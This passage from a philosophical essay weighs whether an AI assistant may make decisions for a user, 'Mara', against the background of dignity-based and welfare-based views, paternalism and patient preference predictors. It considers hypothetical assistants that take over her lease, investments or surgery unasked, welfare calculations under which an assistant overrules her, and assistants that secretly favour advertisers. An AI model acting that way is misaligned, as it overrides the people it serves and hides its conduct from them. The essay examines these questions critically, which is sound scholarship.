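2. So what is good for her is worth caring about only if she is worth caring about.
3. Her own worth can't consist in being good for someone, because that person would have to be worth caring about too, and the explanation would never end.
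4. Since benefits to her matter only because she does, they can't outweigh her worth, just as a means can't outweigh the end that gives it its value.
5. It is therefore wrong to trade a person for benefits or for relief from harm, even if the person is oneself.

Velleman thinks people wrong themselves when they commit suicide on the grounds that life isn't worth living, or offer their own freedom as security for a loan. Even if they are right about the benefits and harms, they wrong themselves because they treat their own persons as one more thing to exchange. He accepts that people are entitled to make mistakes about what is good for them, and that respect for their autonomy can require others to defer to those mistakes, but he denies that they have any special authority over whether they have dignity.

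Frances Kamm argued in 1997 that a person whose whole life was focused on unbearable pain could "decline the honor of being a person". Kamm accepts that being a person has very great value, which normally overrides other things, but thinks conditions can be bad enough to overshadow it. Velleman replies that a person can turn down an honor, but her dignity is a value in her that she can only respect or violate. He also thinks Kamm's example supports his own view, because pain of this kind leaves the patient unable to pursue any end except relief and so has already undermined her rational agency. If her death is justified, he thinks, it is because she can no longer live with dignity.

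That reply works only if the pain has already broken the patient's agency. If her pain is terrible but she can still think clearly and plan her days, Velleman has to say that she may not end her life merely to escape it, and many people will side with Kamm.

A gap in the argument matters more for Mara's case. Even if her good matters only because she does, it doesn't follow that she matters because of her rational agency. Someone who cared about Mara for her own sake might want to spare her a decision that was making her miserable. Velleman holds that the value people appreciate in someone they care about is the same value they respect in her as a rational being. He acknowledges in a footnote that this step needs more justification than he gives there. A welfare theorist can reject the step and still agree that Mara's good matters because she does.

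Velleman's objection has little bearing on most delegation. When Mara lets the assistant find her flat, she gives up some afternoons of searching without giving up her person. It would apply if she decided to stop having opinions altogether because they weren't doing her enough good. She would then be treating her judgement as the smoker treated his life, as something to keep only while it was beneficial.

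### Outsourcing thought to AI

In *Thinking for Yourself*, Lanzing, Nys and Smits apply the idea of duties to oneself to the use of AI. They start from Kant's claims that people have a duty to develop their capacities and may not sell themselves or drink themselves into a stupor. People now use AI to write speeches, complete exams and assess their own performance at work, and they ask it whom to vote for, what causes to support and what to look for in a partner. Lanzing and colleagues accept that these habits may have bad effects, but they worry mainly that people who rely on AI this way express disrespect for their own rationality and credit AI with an authority it doesn't have.

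The worry about misplaced authority is weaker in Mara's case because her assistant is reliable. The charge of disrespect would remain, but it is harder to apply. Kant's duty to develop one's talents is too loose to rule out any particular use of AI, and few uses come close to a stupor, which takes away the ability to reason about anything.

The examples about voting and partners are more persuasive. A person who asks an AI which party would lower her taxes is collecting information, but if she asks which party to support and simply accepts the answer, she has let it decide what she cares about. Lanzing and colleagues also recognize that good uses of AI might improve people's thinking, and that self-tracking might help them know themselves. Mara could ask the assistant to argue against her first choice of flat, and come to understand what she wants better than if she had searched alone.

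### Whether the assistant may refuse

Suppose Mara tells the assistant to decide everything from now on and never to ask her again. She can still revoke this, so it is delegation. Suppose also that she is doing wrong, because she is a Self-Deprecator who thinks she has no right to choose. The company that makes the assistant has to decide how the assistant should respond.

Kant gives the company a reason not to refuse Mara for the sake of her character. He argues (around 6:386) that people have a duty to promote their own perfection and other people's happiness, but not other people's perfection. A person's perfection lies in setting her own ends by her own idea of duty, which nobody else can do for her. If the company refused in order to make Mara more independent, it would be taking over a task that belongs to her and acting paternalistically in Shiffrin's sense.

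Kant's own essay attracted a similar criticism. Freyenhagen (2026), in *Enlightening*, describes a letter of December 1784 in which Johann Georg Hamann complained that Kant was posing as a guardian of immature readers while telling them to do without guardians. Freyenhagen agrees that Kant writes as one of the few who are already enlightened and must enlighten everyone else. An assistant that made Mara think for herself would be in the same position, since she would be deciding only because it had decided that she should. On Garnett's account, refusing to decide for her might not even help. Someone who wants another person to direct her life falls short of being its author if she gets her wish, and also if she has to direct it herself against her will.

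But a company can refuse for other reasons. Kant says at about 6:388 that it is up to other people to decide what belongs to their happiness, but that he may refuse them many things he doesn't think will make them happy, provided they have no right to demand them. Velleman would not snatch a cigarette from anyone's mouth, but he thinks it is wrong to help people do what they shouldn't, so he condemns the tobacco industry. Shiffrin says that courts that refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts need not think they know the weaker party's interests better than she does, because they may simply not want to help exploit her.

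Whether refusing Mara is paternalistic therefore depends on why the company refuses. It may decline to sell a service that invites people to give up on their own judgement, much as a decent barman may decline to serve someone a tenth whisky. This excuse is less convincing if the company takes over everything else for a fee, or if Mara can't get another assistant. Refusing to be an accomplice also makes sense only if there is a wrong to take part in, and none of the arguments so far shows that it is wrong for a customer to delegate because she would rather swim.

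The company has four main options.

- It can comply to the letter, and tell Mara nothing unless she asks. This follows her instruction exactly but makes it very hard for her to exercise the oversight that Kuflik thinks she can't give up. After ten years she might not know what she would be taking back.
- It can comply and keep the delegation easy to reverse. The assistant would record its decisions in a form she can read, return any one of them on request, and warn her before doing anything permanent, such as booking surgery. If the company explains these terms at the start, she can accept them or go elsewhere.
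- It can have the assistant ask again before it begins. Asking whether she means to include her knee, and why she wants to stop deciding, gives her an opportunity to answer for her choice in Westlund's sense. It also might reveal that she thinks she has no right to choose. But if the assistant keeps asking after she has clearly answered, it is pestering her like the parents with their broccoli.
- It can decline. This is easiest to defend for things that only Mara can do. The assistant could write an apology to her brother, but it can't be sorry on her behalf.

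On a dignity-based view, when a person wants an AI assistant to decide for her, the best response is usually to ask her once and then do as she says in a way that can be undone, and to decline the few decisions that would require the assistant to act as her conscience. This treats her answer as settling the question even if it is a bad answer, and it leaves any duty she may have to herself for her to carry out.

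A welfare theorist would have no objection in principle to refusing Mara for her own good. Garnett says that a deferential life lacks one of the things that make lives go well, but he allows that it may be better overall than a life without deference. So the welfare theorist would probably comply too, and would have the assistant check regularly whether the delegation still suited her. How often it should check depends on what checking costs. With invented numbers, suppose there is a 4 percent chance each year that Mara becomes better off deciding for herself without noticing, and that she then loses 10 units of well-being a year until the next review. If each review costs her *c* units in time and annoyance, and reviews take place every *n* years, the average yearly cost is roughly

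c/n + 0.2n

because a change comes, on average, halfway between two reviews. The total is lowest when *n* is the square root of 5*c*. If a review costs half a unit, the assistant should hold one about every nineteen months. If it is a quick question that costs a twentieth of a unit, every six months is best.

The formula assumes that a review provides new information. If the assistant could already tell from Mara's behavior whether she would want her decisions back, a welfare theorist would see little reason to ask her. On a dignity-based view, the assistant would still have to ask before extending the delegation to anything new, because only her answer can authorize it.

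## Whether an assistant may trade a person's agency for better results

In the unasked takeover, the assistant makes Mara's four decisions without giving her a chance to answer, and her life goes better as a result. A welfare theorist who objects has to find a harm large enough to cancel the gain. A defender of the dignity-based view has to explain why the gain doesn't justify the takeover and say whether any gain could.

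### The welfare comparison

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mara's own choices would give her 60 units of well-being and the assistant's would give her 75. Deciding for herself also adds something to her well-being. Call that amount *w*. The takeover makes her better off if

75 > 60 + w

which is true whenever *w* is less than 15. If *w* is 10, she reaches only 70 by deciding for herself, so the assistant should take over. If *w* is 20, she reaches 80, so it should leave her alone.

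This last verdict holds only until the assistant's choices yield more than 80, which will take less than two years if its results improve by 3 units a year. A welfare theorist who put *w* at 40 would only postpone the takeover until the assistant passed 100, a little over eight years away. An assistant that keeps improving will eventually overtake any fixed number, and laboratory estimates of what control is worth don't suggest that *w* is very high.

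The assistant might not keep improving, because even the best flat and job do only so much for a person. If it could never get Mara past 78, a *w* of 20 would protect her permanently. But her protection would depend on that limit, and nobody knows where it is.

The comparison is also unfair to Mara, because it assumes that she chooses without help. The assistant could advise her instead. Suppose she would take its advice often enough to get four fifths of the available improvement, which would bring her to 72 before counting *w*. The takeover would then gain only 3 units over advice, so any *w* above 3 would rule it out. If the assistant's own choices yield *A* units, the takeover beats advice only if

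0.2(A − 60) > w

which requires *A* to exceed 110 if *w* is 10, and 160 if *w* is 20.

This gives the welfare theorist a good objection to most cases where an assistant takes over without asking, since telling Mara about the flat would have done almost as much good. Acting without asking has a real advantage only when there is no time to ask or when she would have rejected the advice. An assistant that followed this calculation would defer to Mara when she agreed with it and overrule her when her disagreement would leave her sufficiently worse off. As *A* rises, rejecting advice harms her more, so the assistant overrules her more often.

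### Whether a larger weight would help

A welfare theorist may reply that *w* isn't fixed, because deciding for oneself matters more when the stakes are higher. Mara surely has more interest in choosing her own treatment than her own broadband contract. But if everything about a decision matters twice as much, her own choice is worth 120, the assistant's is worth 150, and a *w* of 10 becomes 20. The takeover is still better, by 10 units instead of 5. For the reply to succeed, *w* would have to grow at least as fast as the assistant's advantage, and it is hard to see why deciding for herself would benefit Mara more as the assistant got better at deciding for her.

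Another reply is that deciding for oneself has priority over all other goods, so no amount of them can make up for losing any of it. Philosophers call this lexical priority, after the way a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when they share the first. No improvement in jobs or flats could then outweigh *w*. But the anaesthetic for Mara's knee operation carries a tiny risk of brain damage that would end her agency, so on this view the operation would be bad for her however much pain it spared her. She would also be worse off whenever a friend chose the film they watched, however good it was.

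James Griffin's view allows a theorist to give priority only to preventing large losses of control, which avoids these results. But Mara loses little control over her life when the assistant signs one lease, moves one investment or books one operation for her. The assistant could take over her decisions one at a time without any single takeover being large enough for the priority to apply. The theorist can answer that the assistant should assess its takeovers together, as a policy. That seems right, but the theorist then has to work out which rule an assistant should follow.

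### The case for a firm rule

A welfare theorist can recommend a firm rule against an assistant taking over people's decisions unasked, because people's lives will go better under the rule than under case-by-case judgement. Philosophers call this an indirect argument, since well-being justifies the rule but the assistant follows the rule without calculating anyone's well-being.

Part of the argument is that assistants make mistakes. Suppose Mara makes a thousand decisions, and 50 of them are mistakes that the assistant could correct. The assistant spots 90 percent of her mistakes and wrongly objects to 5 percent of her good decisions. If it overruled her whenever it objected, it would overrule 45 mistakes and about 48 good decisions. It would do harm in more than half of the decisions it overruled, although it judges her decisions correctly about 95 percent of the time.

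The other part of the argument concerns trust. A customer who knows that her assistant may act without asking will keep things from it, check her bank account every morning, or stop using it. Suppose a justified takeover gains Mara 5 units, a mistaken one costs her 30, and each takeover costs 2 more in lost trust. If *e* is the share of takeovers that are mistaken, case-by-case judgement beats the rule only if

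5(1 − e) − 30e − 2 > 0

so *e* has to be below 3/35, or about 8.6 percent. To achieve this, the assistant would have to wrongly object to less than half a percent of Mara's good decisions, instead of 5 percent.

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 to set out the values and behavior it wants from Claude. In it, the company generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, but thinks rules make most sense where mistakes are very serious, where judgement may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the system. All three conditions apply when an assistant makes a person's decision without being asked. For example, if a landlord learned that assistants sign a lease for someone whenever they predict a good enough result, the landlord would have a reason to feed them false reviews.

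The assistant's makers may also have interests that conflict with Mara's. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, points out that an assistant can currently favor an advertiser without the user's knowledge. He proposes holding conversational AI to the standard of a fiduciary, someone who must act in a client's best interests, as doctors and lawyers must. These conflicts would do more damage if assistants could act unasked, because an assistant that secretly favored a landlord could act on the landlord's behalf without having to persuade Mara.

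However, a duty to serve Mara's best interests doesn't itself forbid takeovers, and read literally, it might require them. Erickson recognizes this conflict with autonomy. He thinks a fiduciary assistant should be an adviser rather than a moral authority, so it could still give a user information about vaping. But he leaves open how to distinguish harms the assistant should prevent from risks it should leave to the user. He suggests considering whether a harm is acute or chronic, how severe and likely it is, and whether it affects other people. A defender of the dignity-based view would also consider whether the user has competently accepted the risk.

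The indirect argument no longer holds when its supporting facts change. Mara's assistant is reliable by assumption, so its own mistakes can't justify the rule. A welfare theorist could answer that the rule has to cover every assistant on the market, and that customers can't tell which ones are reliable. This is a good answer until independent testers can identify the reliable assistants, at which point the rule could exempt them. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart used the term "rule worship" for following a rule even when one knows that breaking it would have better results.

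The argument from trust also fails if Mara never finds out. Henry Sidgwick accepted in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that a utilitarian might be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to do openly. Welfare theorists can reply that a company with millions of customers couldn't keep such a secret for long. But most people would think a takeover was worse if the company hid it successfully, which suggests that the loss of trust isn't their only objection.

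### Conly's defence of coercive paternalism

Sarah Conly reaches the opposite conclusion in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She cites psychological research showing that people misjudge risks and neglect their own futures in predictable ways, so they often choose means that defeat their own ends. She thinks the state should ban a harmful option, not just discourage it, when the damage is serious enough. Her best-known example is smoking. She would allow such a ban only if it prevents something that conflicts with people's own long-term ends, it works, its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and no other measure would achieve the same thing more efficiently.

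Conly denies that a ban of this kind is disrespectful. Everyone, including legislators, reasons badly in these ways, so a law against smoking doesn't treat some citizens as inferior to others. She also sees little respect in leaving people to fail at what they are trying to do.

Much of this supports the assistant, which serves Mara's ends more effectively than she does. A reliable AI might even avoid the common objection that paternalists have the same biases as the people they want to protect. But a ban on cigarettes is public, voters can repeal it, and it removes one option while leaving smokers to run the rest of their lives. A takeover Mara didn't ask for is private and gives her no say over where she lives. It also usually fails Conly's efficiency test, because the assistant could have just told her about the flat.

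Conly's argument also works best where almost everyone wants the same thing, such as lower pension fees for an identical fund. But whether Mara should take the larger salary or live near her brother depends partly on her ends, and Conly's paternalist is supposed not to override those.

### Agency as a constraint

The welfare-based arguments all treat Mara's agency as something to weigh against other benefits or to protect for their sake. Lillehammer (2012) argues in *Autonomy, Value and the First Person* that even valuing autonomy as an end in itself does not adequately capture the idea that a person's capacity for self-government limits what others may do to her, so he turns to constraints.

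Lillehammer also describes how the question depends on who is asking. A shopper choosing toothpaste thinks about the toothpaste and not normally about his own autonomy. A friend who thinks he is wasting money on an expensive brand does have to consider his autonomy, because she may try to talk him out of buying it but normally may not force him. This helps explain what goes wrong in the takeover. The assistant considers which flat is best for Mara, as she would, but because it is not Mara, it also has to consider whether the choice is its to make.

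On a constraint view, then, the difference between 60 and 75 doesn't entitle the assistant to sign, and neither would a larger difference. Defenders of this view still have to address cases in which following the constraint seems to sacrifice too much.

### Catastrophes

Suppose Mara is about to send her savings to a man who claims to work for her bank. The assistant can see that he is a fraud but cannot reach her before the money leaves. Mill said that if someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the person crossing doesn't want to fall into the river. By the same reasoning, the assistant may delay the transfer until it can warn Mara. She wants to protect her money, and she can still send it afterward.

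Ignorance makes that case fairly easy. It is harder if Mara has an infected knee, understands that she will probably lose her leg without treatment, and still refuses it. The defender of the constraint has to let her refuse. That is difficult to accept, but hospitals already honor such refusals from competent adults, so the theory's implication isn't unusual.

Catastrophes that affect other people are harder for the defender to handle. If Mara is hiking out of reach and a gas leak in her flat endangers twenty neighbors, almost everyone would want the assistant to unlock her door for the fire brigade. The defender can say that this doesn't override her authority, because she has no right to keep firefighters out. But suppose the assistant can rescue the neighbors only by spending her savings, which are hers to control. The defender then has to say that the assistant must let the neighbors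 die, or admit that the constraint has exceptions.

### Agency now or agency later

Ulysses ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without following them to his death. As Lillehammer puts it, he temporarily gave up freedom of choice to protect his self-government in the long run. In *Respect for Personal Autonomy, Human Dignity, and the Problems of Self-Directedness*, Barilan (2011) uses the same story and adds that the act would not have been autonomous if the sailors had tied him up without being asked.

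Suppose Mara has begun to gamble online, and the assistant correctly predicts that in a year she will be unable to stop. If she had asked it in advance to block the sites should she start gambling, it would be following her own earlier instruction, as Ulysses' sailors did when they kept him tied to the mast, but she has made no such request. The restaurant investment threatened only her later options, while gambling threatens her capacity to govern herself, which is what has dignity for Kant. A Kantian may therefore feel more pressure to intervene here than in the restaurant case.

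Much depends on how far Mara's habit has gone. If she already gambles compulsively, she may no longer be competent to decide about gambling, and blocking the sites could help restore her competence. If she is still competent and understands the risk, the constraint protects her choice. For a period in between, nobody will be able to say confidently which is true, and a good assistant would use that time to tell her what it has noticed.

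Barilan's own view fits this period well. He uses "botched autonomy" for careless or self-destructive choices by competent people. He argues that these choices aren't autonomous, so forcibly stopping them doesn't violate respect for autonomy, but it does offend against the person's dignity. People who make such choices can claim only to be left alone, whereas people whose plans express their considered values also deserve active support from others. On this view, the assistant may decline to place Mara's bets, but it may not block her from placing them herself.

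Barilan sets a high standard for autonomy. He writes that being open to critical discussion of fashion and gardening does not yet make someone autonomous, so Mara's choice between two flats might not count as autonomous. The objection to signing her lease for her would then have to rest on dignity. If Barilan is right, dignity protects choices that respect for autonomy doesn't cover, which would answer Macklin's charge that the two are the same. Barilan also recommends humility about other people's choices because observers are often mistaken about them. That is a good reason for people to hold back, but a weaker one for an assistant that rarely makes such mistakes.

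### One person's agency against several others'

In Darwall's three-person case, one violation prevents one other. Suppose instead that if the assistant signed Mara's lease for her, the outcry would spare five of another company's customers the same kind of violation. The constraint still forbids the assistant to sign. Critics such as Samuel Scheffler find this paradoxical, because if such violations are so objectionable, it seems irrational to forbid one that would prevent five others.

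Frances Kamm replies that people have a higher moral status if others may not use them, even to prevent more people from being used. Everyone has this status, including the five, although it does not save them here. Shelly Kagan objects that people would also have a higher status if others had to do more to save them. Kamm's reply therefore explains what the constraint expresses about people, but someone who cares more about rescue can make the same claim for the opposite rule.

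The problem takes an unusual form for software companies because the same system acts for all their customers. Suppose a fault will make the software sign leases for five people tonight without their permission, and engineers can prevent this only by using Mara's account without hers. The company will violate either one claim or five. If the constraint requires each agent to minimize its own violations, the company should use Mara's account. But if the constraint comes from what Mara can demand, the fact that the company has put five other people at risk does not weaken her demand.

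The engineers should try to call her first. If they can't reach her, using her account for a minute to stop five unwanted leases is probably justified, since it does her almost no harm. They would still owe her an explanation and an apology, which suggests that she would have a claim against them.

### Thresholds

A constraint has a threshold if it stops applying when keeping it would lead to a large enough loss. With a threshold of 1,000 units, for example, the assistant may spend Mara's savings without her permission if doing so spares her neighbors a loss of 1,001 units, but not if it spares them a loss of 999. The legal philosopher Michael Moore compared a threshold to a dam, where the rising water has no effect downstream until it spills over the top.

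Critics, notably Larry Alexander, object that any such point is arbitrary. A loss of 999 units has no effect on what the assistant may do, but one more bruised neighbor makes the difference. A common reply is that many real distinctions have no sharp boundary. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, but some men are clearly bald. This explains why nobody can state the threshold precisely, but not why it should be near 1,000 rather than 10 or 1,000,000.

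Letting the threshold vary with the seriousness of the violation helps. The assistant might need only a modest reason to move Mara's money between two nearly identical funds, a much stronger one to spend her savings, and an overwhelming one to have a surgeon operate on her. Engineers would still have to choose some of these thresholds, just as legislators have to choose an age of majority. Welfare theorists also need a number for *w*. But they can say that *w* is a fact about how much people benefit from having control, which research might narrow down, whereas no experiment could discover a moral threshold.

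A defender of the dignity-based view should count only losses to other people towards the threshold. If Mara's own gains also counted, the threshold would just be a very large *w*, and an assistant that could improve her life by 1,001 units would be free to take over. Counting only losses to others fits Groll's view that a competent person's decision excludes her own good from other people's deliberation. The threshold then protects Mara however well the assistant could choose for her, while still allowing it to save the neighbors.

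The defender also has to be careful not to weigh a person's claim to make her own decisions against benefits that don't depend on overriding it. Suppose a company has a hundred million customers, and each would gain 15 units if its assistant took over her decisions without being asked. The total is 1.5 billion units, which would exceed almost any threshold. But the company doesn't need to take over one customer's decisions to benefit the others, so it has no reason to weigh the total against her claim.

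### Views that combine both grounds

David Molyneux argued in 2009 that respect for autonomy matters in medicine for three reasons: it helps produce welfare, it is part of welfare, and it matters independently of welfare. He found the last reason hardest to defend, because most explanations of it cover only some of patients' autonomous decisions and give doctors little guidance about requests that would leave a patient worse off. He thought Darwall's account did better.

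If the assistant is reliable, the first of Molyneux's reasons no longer applies to Mara, and the benefits of the assistant's choices may outweigh the second. His view then protects her agency only because autonomy matters apart from welfare. If that importance is worth, say, 25 units, it adds to *w*. With a *w* of 20, the assistant could still take over if its choices yielded more than 105. If the importance of autonomy instead works as a constraint, as Darwall's account suggests, the assistant must not take over for the sake of Mara's welfare, however much its choices would yield.

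David Enoch distinguishes two values that people call autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say over one's own affairs, and non-alienation is living in a way that fits one's deep commitments. In a 2017 article, he argued that what a person would have agreed to can matter for non-alienation, but that sovereignty requires her actual consent. An assistant that knew a person very well might give her a life that fitted her commitments better than the one she would have chosen. She would have more non-alienation but less sovereignty.

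Enoch's distinction between sovereignty and non-alienation explains how both sides can appeal to Mara's autonomy, but it doesn't settle which value should prevail. If the two are simply goods to weigh against each other, non-alienation will tend to favor the takeover more strongly as assistants get to know people better. Sovereignty would therefore need to be a constraint to protect her.

In *Rights and Agency* (1982), Sen proposed counting the fulfilment of rights among the goals people should promote. In one example, Donna learns that a gang plans to beat up her friend Ali, a shopkeeper. She can find and warn Ali only by breaking into another man's room and going through his papers. A strict constraint against violating rights would forbid the break-in. A simple count of pleasure and pain might permit the beating if enough of the gang enjoyed it. Sen's approach lets Donna break in, because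 Ali's right not to be beaten matters more than the other man's right to privacy.

Sen also allows people to count their own violations of rights as worse than other people's. If an assistant counted its own takeovers as three times as bad as another company's, it would not sign Mara's lease to spare two of that company's customers from takeovers, but it would sign to spare four. This handles emergencies sensibly, since rights can give way to other rights. But Mara's right is still one goal among others, including her own well-being, so a large enough improvement in her life could also outweigh it.

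### The grounds that AI developers give

Anthropic tells Claude to respect "the user's right to make decisions about things within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude may object but should try to do it her way. Claude should also care about her long-term well-being without being paternalistic, and accept only reliance she would endorse on reflection. Anthropic's talk of a right is close to the dignity-based view, but Anthropic also asks Claude to balance the user's autonomy with her well-being and other considerations, and doesn't say whether a large enough benefit could override the right. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's public framework for model behavior, gives a different ground. OpenAI wants its models to follow instructions within set limits instead of acting on their own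 view of what benefits humanity, because it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom" and doesn't want to adjudicate morality on a very broad scale. This ground concerns who should decide, so it counts against the assistant taking over unasked, even if it chooses better than Mara.

In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that AI systems should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorize a system to help them act on their higher-order goals, from imposing such goals on them. Mara authorized nothing, so the assistant's takeover counts as imposition. But they also want models to resist a user's short-term preferences, when necessary, if these conflict with her stated long-term goals. They leave open when a system may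 constrain or resist what a user says she wants for the sake of her long-term flourishing, what should happen if its assessment of her flourishing contradicts her own preferences, and who has the standing to define flourishing. Suppose Mara told the assistant last year that she wanted to save for a house, and today she tells it to put the money into her friend's restaurant. She stated both preferences, and the distinction between consent and imposition doesn't settle whether telling the assistant about the house authorized it to resist her now.

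## Deciding for patients by predicting their choices

Funer and Hempeler (2026) report in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* that about a quarter to a third of hospitalized adults lack the capacity to make important decisions when they come up. Someone else then has to choose for them, and for more than a decade bioethicists have argued about whether software should help by predicting what the patient would have chosen. Welfare-based and dignity-based views can agree about much of this proposal while the patient is unconscious, but they disagree once she is awake.

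### Substituted judgement

Suppose a car hits Mara and she arrives at the hospital unconscious. Without a ventilator she will die, and with one she may live on with severe brain damage. She has left no instructions. In many countries her brother has to make the decision she would have made, rather than the one he prefers or thinks would be best for her. Ethicists call this standard substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that it combines a question about what Mara would decide if she could with the moral claim that others should act on the answer. If she had written an advance directive, a document setting out her wishes for treatment, it would take priority. If nobody knew anything about her values, the decision would depend on her best interests.

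Relatives are not very good at predicting patients' choices. In 2006 Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 studies of surrogates, the people who decide on a patient's behalf. The studies asked patients which treatments they would want in imagined scenarios, and separately asked their surrogates to guess the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* counts 19,526 paired answers from 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. According to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, surrogates guessed correctly 68 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval, 63 to 72 percent). They did better when the scenario involved the patient's current health (79 percent) than when it involved dementia (58 percent). Having one informal conversation about the patient's wishes made no difference.

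Surrogates may be wrong partly because people project their own wishes onto others. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in romantic relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partners' decisions. The participants expected their partners to decide much as they would. Patients' end-of-life preferences also change, and did so unpredictably for about 30 percent of patients in a review cited by *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*. Even a surrogate who remembers exactly what Mara wanted at thirty may therefore be wrong about what she wants at thirty-six.

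### Two kinds of predictor

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor" in 2014. Researchers would survey a large sample of people about what treatment they would want in various situations, and record characteristics such as their age, religion, education and attitudes. A statistical model would then find which characteristics go with which choices. When a patient is unconscious, doctors would enter her characteristics and the model would predict which treatment she most probably would have wanted. Rid and Wendler described three ways to use the prediction. It could inform the discussion between doctors and surrogates, settle the matter unless a surrogate objects, or settle the matter unless there is a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values.

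A predictor like this will often be wrong about unusual people. If most women of Mara's age and background would refuse the ventilator, it will predict that she would refuse too, even if she has always told her friends that she would want every chance. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes training an existing language model further on the patient's own emails, blog posts, medical records and answers to questionnaires. Doctors could question the resulting "digital psychological twin", which would also estimate how strongly Mara holds her preferences and how she would want other people to reach the decision. Rid and Wendler are among the paper's co-authors.

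*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (P4 is short for the personalized predictor) raises a dilemma for this version. If Mara left good evidence of her wishes, her doctors don't need the software, and if she left none, there is nothing to base a prediction on. But much of the evidence people leave is scattered. Ten years of email might contain six relevant remarks, and her brother is unlikely to find them in one night at the hospital.

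### What the tests have found

As of April 2026, when Earp and colleagues published a reply to their critics, nobody had finished and formally tested the kind of personalized predictor they describe. In the closest test so far, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Georg Starke and colleagues used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether a person would want doctors to attempt resuscitation if her heart and breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic facts, a second on information that hospitals usually have on file, and a third on richer information about the person's preferences. They repeatedly trained each model on four fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth. Accuracy reached 70.6 percent, and all three models predicted the answers better than the respondents' partners did.

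The comparison with partners is more informative because it concerns the same people and the same question. The 70.6 percent figure is harder to interpret because if 65 percent of a group want resuscitation, a program that always answers "yes" is right 65 percent of the time, even with no information about individuals. The study also covered only one decision and, like most such studies, compared predictions with what people said about an imagined emergency.

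*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), which defends the personalized version, also cites a study from Stanford and Google DeepMind that used long interviews to build simulations of 1,052 people. The simulations matched people's answers to a general social survey with about 85 percent accuracy. Earp and colleagues say this would be much better than most surrogates if it carried over to medicine. But the figure is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80 percent of their answers, a simulation at 85 percent of that level would match only 68 percent, the same as the surrogates in the 2006 review. By contrast, *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that richer descriptions of a person fail to make language models faithful to her as an individual.

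So the software may already predict patients' choices slightly better than relatives do on some questions, but it is still far from perfect. Many of its critics would object to it even if its predictions were always right.

### Whether a correct prediction respects the patient

Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler answered a range of these objections in 2022, and even some critics of the predictor found their defense convincing.

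One complaint is that the predictor uses facts about other people that have nothing to do with the patient's reasons. The philosopher Stephen John imagines an elderly Catholic woman who thinks her religion should bear on her treatment but her age should not, while the software uses both. Jardas and his co-authors reply that the software treats her age as evidence of what she would choose, not as a reason for choosing it. Being born in the Midwest might predict that someone would refuse aggressive treatment, although nobody refuses it because of where they were born. This reply seems right. Earp and colleagues add that we don't require human surrogates to know the patient's reasons either. If Mara's brother remembers that she never wanted to be on a ventilator but has forgotten why, he can still respect her wishes.

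A deeper objection is that a prediction, however accurate, is not a decision. Funer and Hempeler take this point from Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote in 1990 that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". When Mara signs a directive refusing a ventilator, she tells her doctors what she prefers and also decides the matter, much as someone who says "I promise" makes a promise. A prediction that she would have signed, even one certain to be correct, leaves the matter undecided. Funer and Hempeler conclude that developers should put at least as much effort into helping people write directives as into predicting their choices. Earp and colleagues don't dispute that directives come first, but point out that decades of campaigns have persuaded too few people to write them.

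Annoni similarly argues that respecting a person's autonomy involves more than satisfying her preferences. His example is a doctor who tricks a patient into taking a placebo that gives her the relief she wanted. McFarland (2025) answers that people tell AI therapists things they don't tell humans, so software might learn their wishes better than anyone else could. That would make the predictions more accurate, but Annoni's objection wasn't about accuracy. Still, his example doesn't fit a patient in a coma, who can't be consulted, because his patient is awake and the doctor could have told her the truth and let her choose.

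The patient may also never have agreed to the method. Mainz (2022) points out in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences* that people have preferences about how others work out their preferences. Mara might be horrified to have software read her messages to her brother. Most people don't seem to mind, at least in the abstract. In the largest survey on the subject, nearly 80 percent of patients wanted doctors to use a predictor in some way if it made surrogates more accurate, though only 7 percent wanted it to override their family's objections. About 15 percent didn't want it used at all.

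Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler accept that a patient's opposition is a reason not to use the predictor, but deny that this reason concerns her autonomy. They imagine an unconscious woman who never wanted her birthplace to influence decisions about her. The software has a 75 percent chance of identifying the treatment she would want if it uses her birthplace, and a 55 percent chance if it doesn't. They think respect for her autonomy favors using her birthplace, because her life is then more likely to go on as she would have wanted, and that this must be weighed against her wish about the method. They illustrate how little the method usually matters with a game show in which you win a million dollars if your spouse correctly guesses all your treatment preferences. You would want her to use whatever method worked best.

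The game show supports their point less than they suggest, because its prize is for correct guesses, so only correctness matters there. The woman in the other example did more than have a preference, because while she was competent she told other people how they could make decisions about her body. In *Sovereignty, authenticity and the patient preference predictor*, Schwan treats a patient's decision against using the predictor as a matter of her sovereignty over her affairs. On that view, the woman's autonomy counts against entering her birthplace into the predictor, even though leaving it out makes her less likely to get the right treatment.

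### If the prediction were perfect

Even if the software never made mistakes, it would matter what it predicted. Earp and colleagues give the example of a patient with a morbid fear of needles, who would have refused an injection even though her deeper values gave her every reason to accept it. Following Schwan, they want the software to identify the treatment that fits her values, not the choice she would have made. For most patients the two are the same, so we can assume for now that they are for Mara too.

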